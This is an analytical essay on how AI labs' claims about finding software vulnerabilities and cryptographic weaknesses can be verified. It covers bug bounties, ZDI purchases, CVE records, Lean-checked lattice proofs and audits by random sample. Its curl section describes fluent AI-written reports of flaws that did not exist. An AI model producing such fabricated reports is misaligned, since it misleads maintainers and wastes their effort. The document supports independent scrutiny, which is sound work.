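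XBOW's record fits this pattern. At 7 points each, its 433 accepted reports would earn 3,031 points without a single bounty. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts XBOW's total bounties since February 2024 at under $40,000 and relays a colleague's finding that about 90% of its score came from cross-site scripting. XBOW's announcement left out both details. The writer is building a company in the same field and so has a reason to be harsh, but anyone could see the earnings on XBOW's public profile.

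XBOW received under $40,000 in bounties for at least 433 accepted reports, or less than $93 each. HackerOne's annual report drew on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties, or about $970 per report (HackerOne, 2026). The periods differ, and it isn't clear how many of the 92,194 came from unpaid programmes. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain unless XBOW's reports were mostly unpaid or minor. De Moor conceded that the bounties didn't cover the cost of running the system.

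Waisman (August 2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would stop trying to top the leaderboard. He wrote that the ranking proved an AI could perform "at the highest level of security research". It supports only the narrower claim that an AI system could find hundreds of real flaws in live websites without seeing their source code, which was already impressive for 2025.

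Soon after XBOW's rise, HackerOne changed its ranking so that individuals now compete separately from companies and other groups. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* also points readers to separate measures of how often a finder's reports are valid and how severe they are. Those would be better numbers for an AI lab to cite than its rank.

### What a payment shows

A paid bounty is better evidence than most of the confirmations discussed so far, because the company knows its own system, can test the attack on it, and saves money by rejecting the report. Programmes pay by severity, so the amount also indicates how serious the company judged the flaw to be. GitHub's public programme now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw.

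Outsiders usually can't see the flaws behind a HackerOne score. Many programmes are private, so only invited researchers can take part, and XBOW worked in both public and private ones. Most of its reports are still hidden, which leaves anyone checking a claim with little more than its points and perhaps its total earnings. The confidentiality makes sense for the companies, since few want to publish a list of flaws in their own websites.

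Counting paid reports without the amounts is also misleading, because programmes pay for minor bugs. In its invite-only tier, GitHub offers $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one (*Next chapter*, 2026). Researchers can qualify for that tier with seven low-severity findings or one critical finding. A company may also pay a small bounty because disputing the report would cost more.

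A payment also doesn't show whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, asks researchers whether they used AI. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share who said they used "some form of AI" rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% in spring 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie. But their answers don't distinguish between a system that did everything and a chatbot that only corrected the grammar.

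### ZDI buys the flaw before the vendor sees it

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerabilities in other companies' products. Its staff verify each flaw, its impact and its severity, then pay the finder, and only afterwards tell the vendor.

ZDI spends its own money on a flaw before the vendor hears about it, and this order matters for verification. In an ordinary bounty, the vendor judges flaws that embarrass it, whereas ZDI has no product to defend. Zero Day Initiative's *Adventures in Disclosure* stresses that vendors contribute nothing to the cost. Trend Micro gets its return from the information, which it uses to protect its customers. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, those customers may receive protection at the same time as ZDI notifies the vendor.

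ZDI is also selective about the flaws it buys. In valuing a flaw, it considers whether the product is widely deployed, whether the default settings expose the flaw, and how much control an attacker would gain. A purchase therefore suggests that the flaw matters, which a CVE number doesn't. A refusal is much harder to interpret because ZDI may make no offer "for any or no reason", according to Zero Day Initiative's *Program Benefits*. If an AI lab sold ZDI twenty flaws, the sales would be good evidence for those flaws, but outsiders would also want to know how many the lab had offered.

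ZDI's hacking contest, Pwn2Own, tests whether an exploit works, which bounties often don't. Contestants attack the product live in front of the organisers, so nobody has to argue about severity ratings when the target has visibly been taken over. Pwn2Own Berlin ran from 14 to 16 May 2026, according to Trend Micro (2026), and the first day produced four confirmed exploits and $285,000 in prizes. A live exploit there would be very convincing evidence for a lab that claims its model can write exploits, although the audience wouldn't see how many people had helped to prepare it or how many attempts had failed.

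The contest also has limited room. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reported that submissions had risen by 450%, and that ZDI turned away researchers with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Some of them then published their findings. ZDI's ordinary purchasing was also under strain. Creative Collaboration's *AI has led to a zero-day bug discovery crisis* (2026) reported that, with a week of April left, ZDI had received 490% more submissions than in April 2025.

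The other limit is timing. OpenAI notes that nobody successfully attacked Firefox in Berlin. Most of the registered teams had withdrawn after Mozilla fixed a flaw that OpenAI had found. Someone who saw only the results would not know this and might conclude that Firefox was secure.

### Too many bad reports, then too many good ones

By spring 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described their quality as "way higher than ever before". A few months earlier, he had shut down curl's bounty because so many of the reports were worthless.

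That bounty had started in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In its earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025, fewer than 5% did, and many of the rest were fluent AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, before the bounty ended Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

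curl seems to have had it unusually bad. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures showing that reports to similar paid programmes, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year.

curl tried taking reports on GitHub for a month, disliked it, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without any rewards. The flood came back, but this time the reports were good. By late April the share that curl confirmed was back to around 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg. It is tempting to credit the end of the bounty, since people who only wanted money had less reason to write. Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), gave a different explanation: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

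Both explanations are probably partly right. VulnCheck (2026) saw the same shift from slop to decent reports in its own reporting service, which supports the explanation that tools improved. But organisations that still paid for bug reports had much more trouble that spring. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Elastic, which runs a bounty on HackerOne, also found that a jump in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026 brought more noise.

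In spring 2026 HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which it runs, for nearly the opposite reason: AI had made flaws much faster to find than to fix, so paying mostly for discovery no longer made much sense. Software companies fund the scheme to reward people who find flaws in open-source projects, and it had paid for curl's bounty. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to fixes, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js lost its funding as a result and paused its own bounty, as its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

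GitHub kept paying for reports, but from 27 July it cut public bounties by at least half at every severity level and moved its best rewards to the invite-only tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). This seems a sensible way to attract careful researchers, but it also means that more of the most valuable verdicts will come from programmes that outsiders can't see into.

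HackerOne's latest figures are from November. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) says that report volume in the third quarter was 130% higher than a year earlier, the highest on record, and that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving. HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before submitting to a paid programme. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports and close those they classify as clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. If the finder comments on the closure, a person looks at the report again.

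Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple cases, but gives no error rates. This matters to a lab that wants its findings judged independently, because the first and sometimes only verdict on a rejected report may now come from another AI. Accepted reports are also piling up. According to HackerOne's annual report, companies had 131% more valid reports left to fix than in 2024, so a strict count of resolved reports, like the 12.5% for XBOW, would be even more unfair to a finder today.

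### What HackerOne sells, and to whom

HackerOne charges the companies that run programmes on its platform. Its 2023 terms set a default fee of 20% on top of rewards, and it later moved towards subscriptions, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. A percentage fee gives a platform some reason to favour large bounties, while a subscription gives it more reason to keep customers happy, and customers overwhelmed by reports mostly want fewer of them.

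HackerOne also sells a service for handling the flood of reports, h1 Validation, which it launched in spring 2026. The service combines AI agents and human experts to work out which flaws are exploitable. In the announcement, HackerOne named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as reasons why companies would need it, and listed Anthropic among its customers. The more people believe the labs' claims, the easier this service should be to sell. The figure of about 25% confirmed exploitable comes from the same announcement, where HackerOne used it to argue that the extra reports contain real danger. Its chief executive made the same argument in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. The figure may well be right, but only HackerOne has the data needed to check it.

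HackerOne also has a tie to OpenAI, the other leading lab, which funds Patch the Planet, according to HackerOne's announcement. HackerOne handles the intake, triage and tracking of the programme's reports.

These interests probably have little effect on any single bounty verdict, because the company that owns the system makes the final decision and pays the bounty. They are a bigger concern for HackerOne's platform-wide statistics and for reports that its staff or agents close before the company sees them.

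### What HackerOne would have to publish

HackerOne could become a useful verifier, but its existing records wouldn't be enough. Labs send most of their findings straight to open-source maintainers, and OpenAI generally stays out of bounties. A proper test would need a lab to run its model against a fixed list of programmes for a fixed period, with the companies' consent, from an account that HackerOne had labelled as the lab's. Afterwards, HackerOne would have to publish:

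- the outcome of every report, including those the lab withdrew, along with the number of findings that the lab's staff discarded before submission
- whether an AI agent, a HackerOne analyst or the company made each decision, and which model the agents used, since a lab's model could otherwise end up judging its own findings
- the severity that the company settled on and the bounty it paid, for accepted reports only
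- the same figures for human researchers and rival systems in the same programmes
- any money that HackerOne receives from the lab.

None of this requires naming a customer or describing a flaw, so confidentiality isn't a good excuse for withholding it. The lab would have to supply the number of discarded findings itself, and ideally the logs to back it up.

Readers would also need to see some of the reports. HackerOne could pick a random sample, wait until the companies had fixed the flaws, and ask permission to publish. Some companies would refuse, probably more often when the flaw was embarrassing, so HackerOne should also publish the number of refusals and the severity of the withheld reports.

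## Cryptographic weaknesses that were announced but not published

The flaws in the earlier cases were each in a particular program or website, whose owner could judge the report and fix the problem. A weak cryptographic algorithm may have no such owner. These algorithms are mathematical methods for scrambling data or proving who sent it, and thousands of products from different vendors may use the same one. No single vendor can patch a weakness in the mathematics. Everyone has to switch to another algorithm, which can take years, so a 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense.

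On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs that anyone can check by computer. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but didn't name the algorithms.

### Four papers with proofs that a computer can check

Most encryption on the web relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore chosen replacements, called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, which have built-in patterns that make the encryption and signatures more efficient but might also help an attacker.

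Anthropic's main result is a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better ordinary-computer attacks against any mainstream lattice system.

The papers come with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic or follow a long argument themselves. Lean is good at catching small slips. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the program, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

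Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to read the theorem to see what was proved. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 10 is divisible by 7, which is true but useless because there are no such numbers. A theorem about an attack could similarly be correct but include a condition that makes it much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that formal proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking this often takes human experts. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) adds that the Lean theorems don't match every claim in Anthropic's papers, and links to a list of the differences that Anthropic published with the code.

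### What the reviewers added

Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the group's launch on 29 November, when people online were speculating that AI had broken encryption. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity.

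The panel's most useful contribution was to work out how many steps the attack would take in practice. Anthropic's theorem describes how that number grows as the lattices get larger, which may be of very little help in judging the attack at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(20 log n) steps, using logarithms to base 2. At n = 256, the new attack is far slower, taking 2^1280 steps compared with 2^256 for the old one. At n = 4096, the new attack is faster, taking 2^2880 steps compared with 2^4096, but neither attack is feasible at any size where the new one is faster.

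In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The new attack's advantage comes from making each lattice component larger, but the standards increase security by using more components of the same size. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the number of operations needed to break the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

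On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography, as Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported. NIST chose these standards, so it has some interest in defending them. CIRG isn't entirely detached either, since one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design the schemes behind both. But the panel gave its reasons, and any cryptographer can take the published attack and redo the cost estimate. (The panel used AI models to help with its own estimate, without saying which ones.)

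None of these reviews examined how much of the work Anthropic's model did. A Lean proof is equally valid whether a model or a person wrote it. The results are some circumstantial evidence that the model is capable, because specialists had studied these problems for years without finding this attack, but a very good specialist employed by Anthropic could also have found it.

Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on other systems is harder to interpret. A failed search is reassuring only if the searcher was capable and tried hard, and a proof can't show either. CIRG still counted the results on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It also asked labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

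### Weaknesses that only officials can confirm

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

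Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

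Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the most direct outside confirmation. On 3 December he told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA.

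The NCSC's description of the discovery as "valid" deserves a fair amount of weight, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, and has access to people who could check. But it's unclear whether British experts tested the discovery themselves or relied on the NSA's analysis. The description of it as "new" is weaker evidence, because an intelligence agency that had known about the weakness for years would be unlikely to admit it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

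The discovery was also useful to officials, because both agencies already wanted organisations to migrate. Whitehouse used it to stress that the existing British deadlines "aren't optional".

The organisations' actions since then are probably better evidence than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says that Google and Mozilla have also sped up their moves. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. This would be a lot to do in response to an empty claim, though it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

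NIST's statement doesn't help much here. As Soghoian notes, its expression of confidence refers to the research Anthropic reported, which appears to mean the lattice papers.

### What each kind of checking supports

| Part of the claim | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Anyone can run the Lean check and read the theorems | US and British officials vouch for them |
| New | Specialists can compare them with published work | The NCSC's word; secret earlier discovery is possible |
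| Serious | Little practical effect on current standards, according to CIRG | Serious enough for the NSA to urge faster migration |
| Exploitable | Far beyond any practical attack | Not disclosed |
| Found by the model | Anthropic's word | The labs' word, with almost no detail |
| Number | Four papers | Not disclosed |
| Beyond other models | Not tested | Two labs found weaknesses separately |

The joint statement credits researchers who were testing models, but doesn't specify what the models did or how much people helped. Officials who hadn't seen the logs could confirm every mathematical detail without knowing either.

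It's also unclear whether the two labs found the same weakness. Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, while the labs wrote of weaknesses. If both found the same one, that would be good evidence that it is real, but would also suggest that a third lab could find it soon.

The secrecy also biases the public record. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. If labs publish the harmless results and withhold the dangerous ones, anyone who judges their models by published work will tend to underestimate them.

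### Whether an algorithm can have a CVE number

CVE records exist for algorithms. Two of them cover old hash functions: CVE-2004-2761 for MD5 and CVE-2005-4900 for SHA-1. In both cases, researchers had already shown publicly that the function was unsafe.

The withheld weaknesses couldn't have a useful public record yet. A record has to identify what is affected and link to a public source, so it would reveal the algorithm. Somebody could reserve a number and leave the record empty, but this would show only that they had reserved a number. Neither lab could assign a number itself, because each can do so only for its own products.

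The lattice attack probably doesn't qualify for a CVE number, since it doesn't make any product less secure in practice. A CVE search would therefore miss both cases.

### The argument over secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that there is no quick fix to release alongside the details. The NCSC's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to migrate even their highest-priority systems. Migration also doesn't protect old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Publishing a method for breaking the encryption could permanently expose that data.

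Even naming the algorithm carries some risk, because other labs would then know where to point their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and argued that officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

Secrecy may not last long, however. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't.

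Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA, another widely used system, might be acceptable as a stopgap. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. An engineer with a limited budget can't tell whether Prince knew something that Valsorda didn't or was just being cautious. Soghoian worries that people will panic and rush upgrades, which could cost more than a planned migration and take important systems down.

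A broader argument also supports doing this research in the open. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography, because the world is now choosing new algorithms and could gain confidence in the ones that withstand the attacks.

Withholding the methods seems right for now. The case for hiding which algorithms are affected is weaker, since the NSA's advice has already led experts to guess. The case for withholding a general description of the models' part, such as whether a person suggested the main idea, seems weaker still. The labs do have some reason to withhold exact timelines, because a rival who learned that a model had needed only an afternoon would know the search was easy.

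### Ways to check a secret result

The labs could publish hash commitments, the fingerprints that Anthropic already uses for software flaws, but the joint statement contains none. Each committed file should include the attack, its estimated cost, the model version and the full logs, so that outsiders could eventually check the model's contribution as well as the mathematics. The file should also include random text, because otherwise somebody could guess the contents of a short document and test the guess against the fingerprint.

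An outside service should date the fingerprint, but many timestamping services rely on digital signatures, which could be among the systems affected. The labs could use a post-quantum signature or print the fingerprint in a newspaper.

If an attack is practical to run, a demonstration would be much more convincing than a fingerprint. Green notes that full attacks like the one on HAWK are very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. For a withheld attack, a trusted reviewer could create a fresh key and ask the lab to break it, without seeing the method. This wouldn't work for an attack that makes breaking a key slightly easier but still infeasible.

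Such cases would need a review panel with access to the details. CIRG's two-week private review of the lattice papers is a reasonable model, but many of the best people couldn't take part if the work were classified. CIRG has members in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany, and the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research.

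A panel would also need permission to publish its verdict, even an unfavourable one. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the weaknesses are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak publicly. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak publicly. A sensible compromise would let the panel publicly answer a fixed set of questions: whether the attack is correct, how much it improves on earlier ones, and how much human help the model had.

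The labs also have not set a date for publishing the details. They could commit to one now and let an independent panel postpone it if too many critical systems were still exposed. If publication depended only on migration being complete, it might never happen, because some old systems will probably never be upgraded.

Outside testing is likely to get harder. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and the NSA is considering limits on commercial users too. The safeguards make sense, but they would also stop outsiders from rerunning the search with public models, as several companies did for the FreeBSD flaw. A review panel would therefore need access to the unrestricted models as well as the labs' results.

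## Checking tens of thousands of findings

A handful of cryptographers could spend two weeks on Anthropic's four lattice papers before publication, but nobody can give each of its software findings that much attention. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic had 31,590 candidate findings that no outside security firm had reviewed, and the public systems for recording flaws were also short of capacity.

### Twice as many CVE records

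CNAs published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, took these counts from the official CVE List. The monthly total nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Two thirds of the increase came from six CNAs: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty companies, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues think this means that the owners of code have gained the most from AI bug-finding so far. That is plausible, but changes in how vendors count bugs may explain some of the growth. Mozilla, for example, once put hundreds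 of bugs into three records and now publishes a separate record for each bug.

The growth had already overwhelmed the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. NIST, which runs the database, announced on 15 April 2026 that it would stop trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST had analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and was still falling behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." In 2025 NIST averaged about 3,500 records a month, roughly a fifth of what CNAs published in October 2026.

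NIST now prioritises flaws that attackers have already used and flaws in software that the US government uses or classes as critical, according to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST hasn't scheduled them for analysis. It moved its backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. Anybody can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, and NIST will do it if it has the resources.

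The change to severity scores matters more for checking a lab's claims. NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one, so a vendor's rating of its own flaw will often be the only one in the database. NIST had no product to defend or discovery to promote, though its scores weren't always good, as the 9.8 for curl's harmless bug showed. Under the CVE Program's pilot for AI companies, a lab could supply the finding, the CVE number and the only severity score.

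CISA has a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported in September that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released its baseline measurements. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the data is getting better.

### One government pays for the list

The US government has been the CVE Program's only funder since it began, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 this dependence nearly halted the programme. MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new records after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The programme's board met that day and confirmed that there would be no interruption, thanks to "prompt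 action by government partners". The government had only extended the contract, and people in the field expected another crisis in spring 2026.

The CVE Program avoided a second funding crisis. At a Board meeting in January 2026, it told members that its funding would not run out in March and that planning extended well beyond then. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the money had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. It also quotes CISA's acting director, who said the programme was "fully funded".

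It probably is, but outsiders can't see for how long or on what terms. At the January meeting a Board member asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the Secretariat, which MITRE staffs, said it couldn't provide it. A proposal reported in June could make the arrangement firmer by writing CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme slow to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

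CISA has argued against handing the programme to private organisations because they would have conflicts of interest. The concern is fair, because AI labs and security companies both have something to gain from the numbers. But if the government is the only funder, numbering could stop when its funding does. Had that happened in 2025, the main public record of AI-found flaws would have been scattered project advisories and the labs' own lists.

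### A backlog that grows by 64 a day

Anthropic's dashboard gives enough information to estimate how fast its own queue is growing. There were 164 days between the May and November snapshots.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | +27 |
| Not reviewed by those firms | 21,119 | 31,590 | +64 |

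At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic's models produced no more candidates. They would have to work more than three times as fast just to stop the backlog growing. They seem to have slowed down. The count of reviewed findings rose by about 32 a day until 26 August and about 20 a day after that. But Anthropic may have removed some findings from the count, which would make the recent pace look slower than it was.

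The growth in candidates is also approximate. Only the November figures cover all Claude models, so some of the 14,947 extra candidates may be older ones that Anthropic hadn't previously counted. The firms don't have to review everything, because Anthropic sent about 3,200 findings straight to maintainers. That still leaves roughly 28,000 candidates that probably nobody outside Anthropic has examined.

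### What 6,009 valid findings show about the rest

The reviews alone don't justify applying the firms' 94.2% true positive rate (6,009 of 6,376) to all 37,966 candidates.

The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 15.8% to 99.0%. It is 15.8% if every unreviewed candidate is false, because then only the 6,009 that the firms confirmed are real. It is 99.0% if every unreviewed candidate is real, because then the only false ones are the 367 that the firms reviewed and didn't confirm. If half of the unreviewed candidates are real, the share is 57%. The firms' verdicts are compatible with all of these, so narrowing the range requires some reason to think that the reviewed findings resemble the unreviewed ones.

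The reviewed findings probably don't represent the rest. Anthropic asks the firms to review critical and high-severity findings first, and in May the model had given one of those ratings to about nine in ten of the findings under review. Echo warned, according to Help Net Security, that the rate in May might reflect only how good the best candidates were.

It isn't obvious which way the bias goes. A model's most severe findings may be its most reliable because they come with dramatic crashes, in which case the rest of the queue is probably less reliable. Alternatively, the flaws a model invents may tend to be serious ones, so the top of the queue would contain more mistakes than the bottom. The unfiltered, mostly low-rated November batch for curl gives a small hint, since 91% of its findings were real defects (though curl accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities). But that was one project, and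 Lbath and colleagues found that confirmation rates ranged from about 5% of curl's reports in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

A random sample avoids the problem because every candidate has the same chance of being picked, regardless of the model's assessment of it. Suppose reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen candidates and found that the same share, about 377, were real. The margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.942 × 0.058 ÷ 400), or 2.3 percentage points. A range calculated this way contains the true share about 95% of the time. Anthropic could then say that between about 34,900 and 36,600 of its candidates were real.

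So reviewing 400 randomly chosen findings would give better evidence about the whole set than the 6,376 reviews that Anthropic has already paid for. At their average pace, the firms could review those 400 in 15 days.

### An audit that the lab can't steer

Anthropic could draw such a sample itself, but then outsiders would have to trust it not to draw again if the result was disappointing. A better audit would go in this order:

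1. The lab fixes its list of candidates and publishes the total, along with a fingerprint of each one. Anthropic's ledger has only 7,349 entries, so most of its candidates don't have a public fingerprint yet. An outside service should date the list.
2. An outsider draws the sample using numbers that nobody could have known in advance, such as the results of a lottery held the following day.
3. The outsider chooses the reviewers and hides the model's severity ratings from them. It also mixes in some reports that it knows to be false, to measure how often the reviewers make mistakes.
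4. The outsider publishes a verdict for every fingerprint in the sample, including "false" and "could not tell". This reveals nothing that would help an attacker.
5. The real flaws go to their maintainers, and the outsider later publishes how many they accepted as vulnerabilities.

The lab has to commit to its list before the draw, because otherwise it could quietly drop any weak candidates that were drawn. It should also publish every verdict, because if reviewers couldn't decide on 20 of the 400 and the lab left those out, the reported rate could be off by as much as five percentage points.

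Duplicates can also inflate the count. They made up 22.5% of Anthropic's ledger, so 36,000 real candidates might be far fewer than 36,000 distinct flaws. Reviewers can correct for this by searching the full list for copies of each finding they sample. If three candidates describe the same flaw, each counts as a third. Reviewers then add up these fractions for the real flaws in the sample and scale up the total to estimate the number of distinct flaws in the full list.

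A sample of 400 may also include very few critical findings, which matter most for a claim of offensive capability, so those need a separate sample. In November the firms agreed with 56% of the model's critical ratings on the ledger. A random sample of 200 critical findings with the same result would put the true rate of agreement within about seven percentage points of 56%.

A lab could delete its weakest candidates before step 1. That would be fine as long as it announced the smaller total, because the audit result would then apply to the published number. A more serious objection is that reviewers would spend part of the two weeks on trivial bugs while critical ones waited. The delay would harm users, but it seems justified once or twice a year because so many decisions rely on the total.

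### What public records show so far

Outsiders can also try to check the labs' claims by looking for effects of the claimed capabilities. In the largest such attempt so far, Lbath and colleagues searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence of what AI systems had done, and compared it with a decade of CVE records, disclosure timelines and lists of exploited flaws.

They grade each result on who vouches for it (E1 to E3) and on how often the system's output is correct (C0 to C3).

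| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The organisation that built the system reports the result |
| E2 | The report includes details that others can check, such as named targets or advisories |
| E3 | An independent party confirms the result |
| C0 | Most of the output is wrong |
| C1 | Most of it is right |
| C2 | It is right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no rate for experts exists |
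| C3 | It reaches C2 on code that experts and fuzzers had searched for years |

A separate scale covers autonomy. At its fourth level, A4, the system completes the task on a given target without human help, though people may check the results afterwards.

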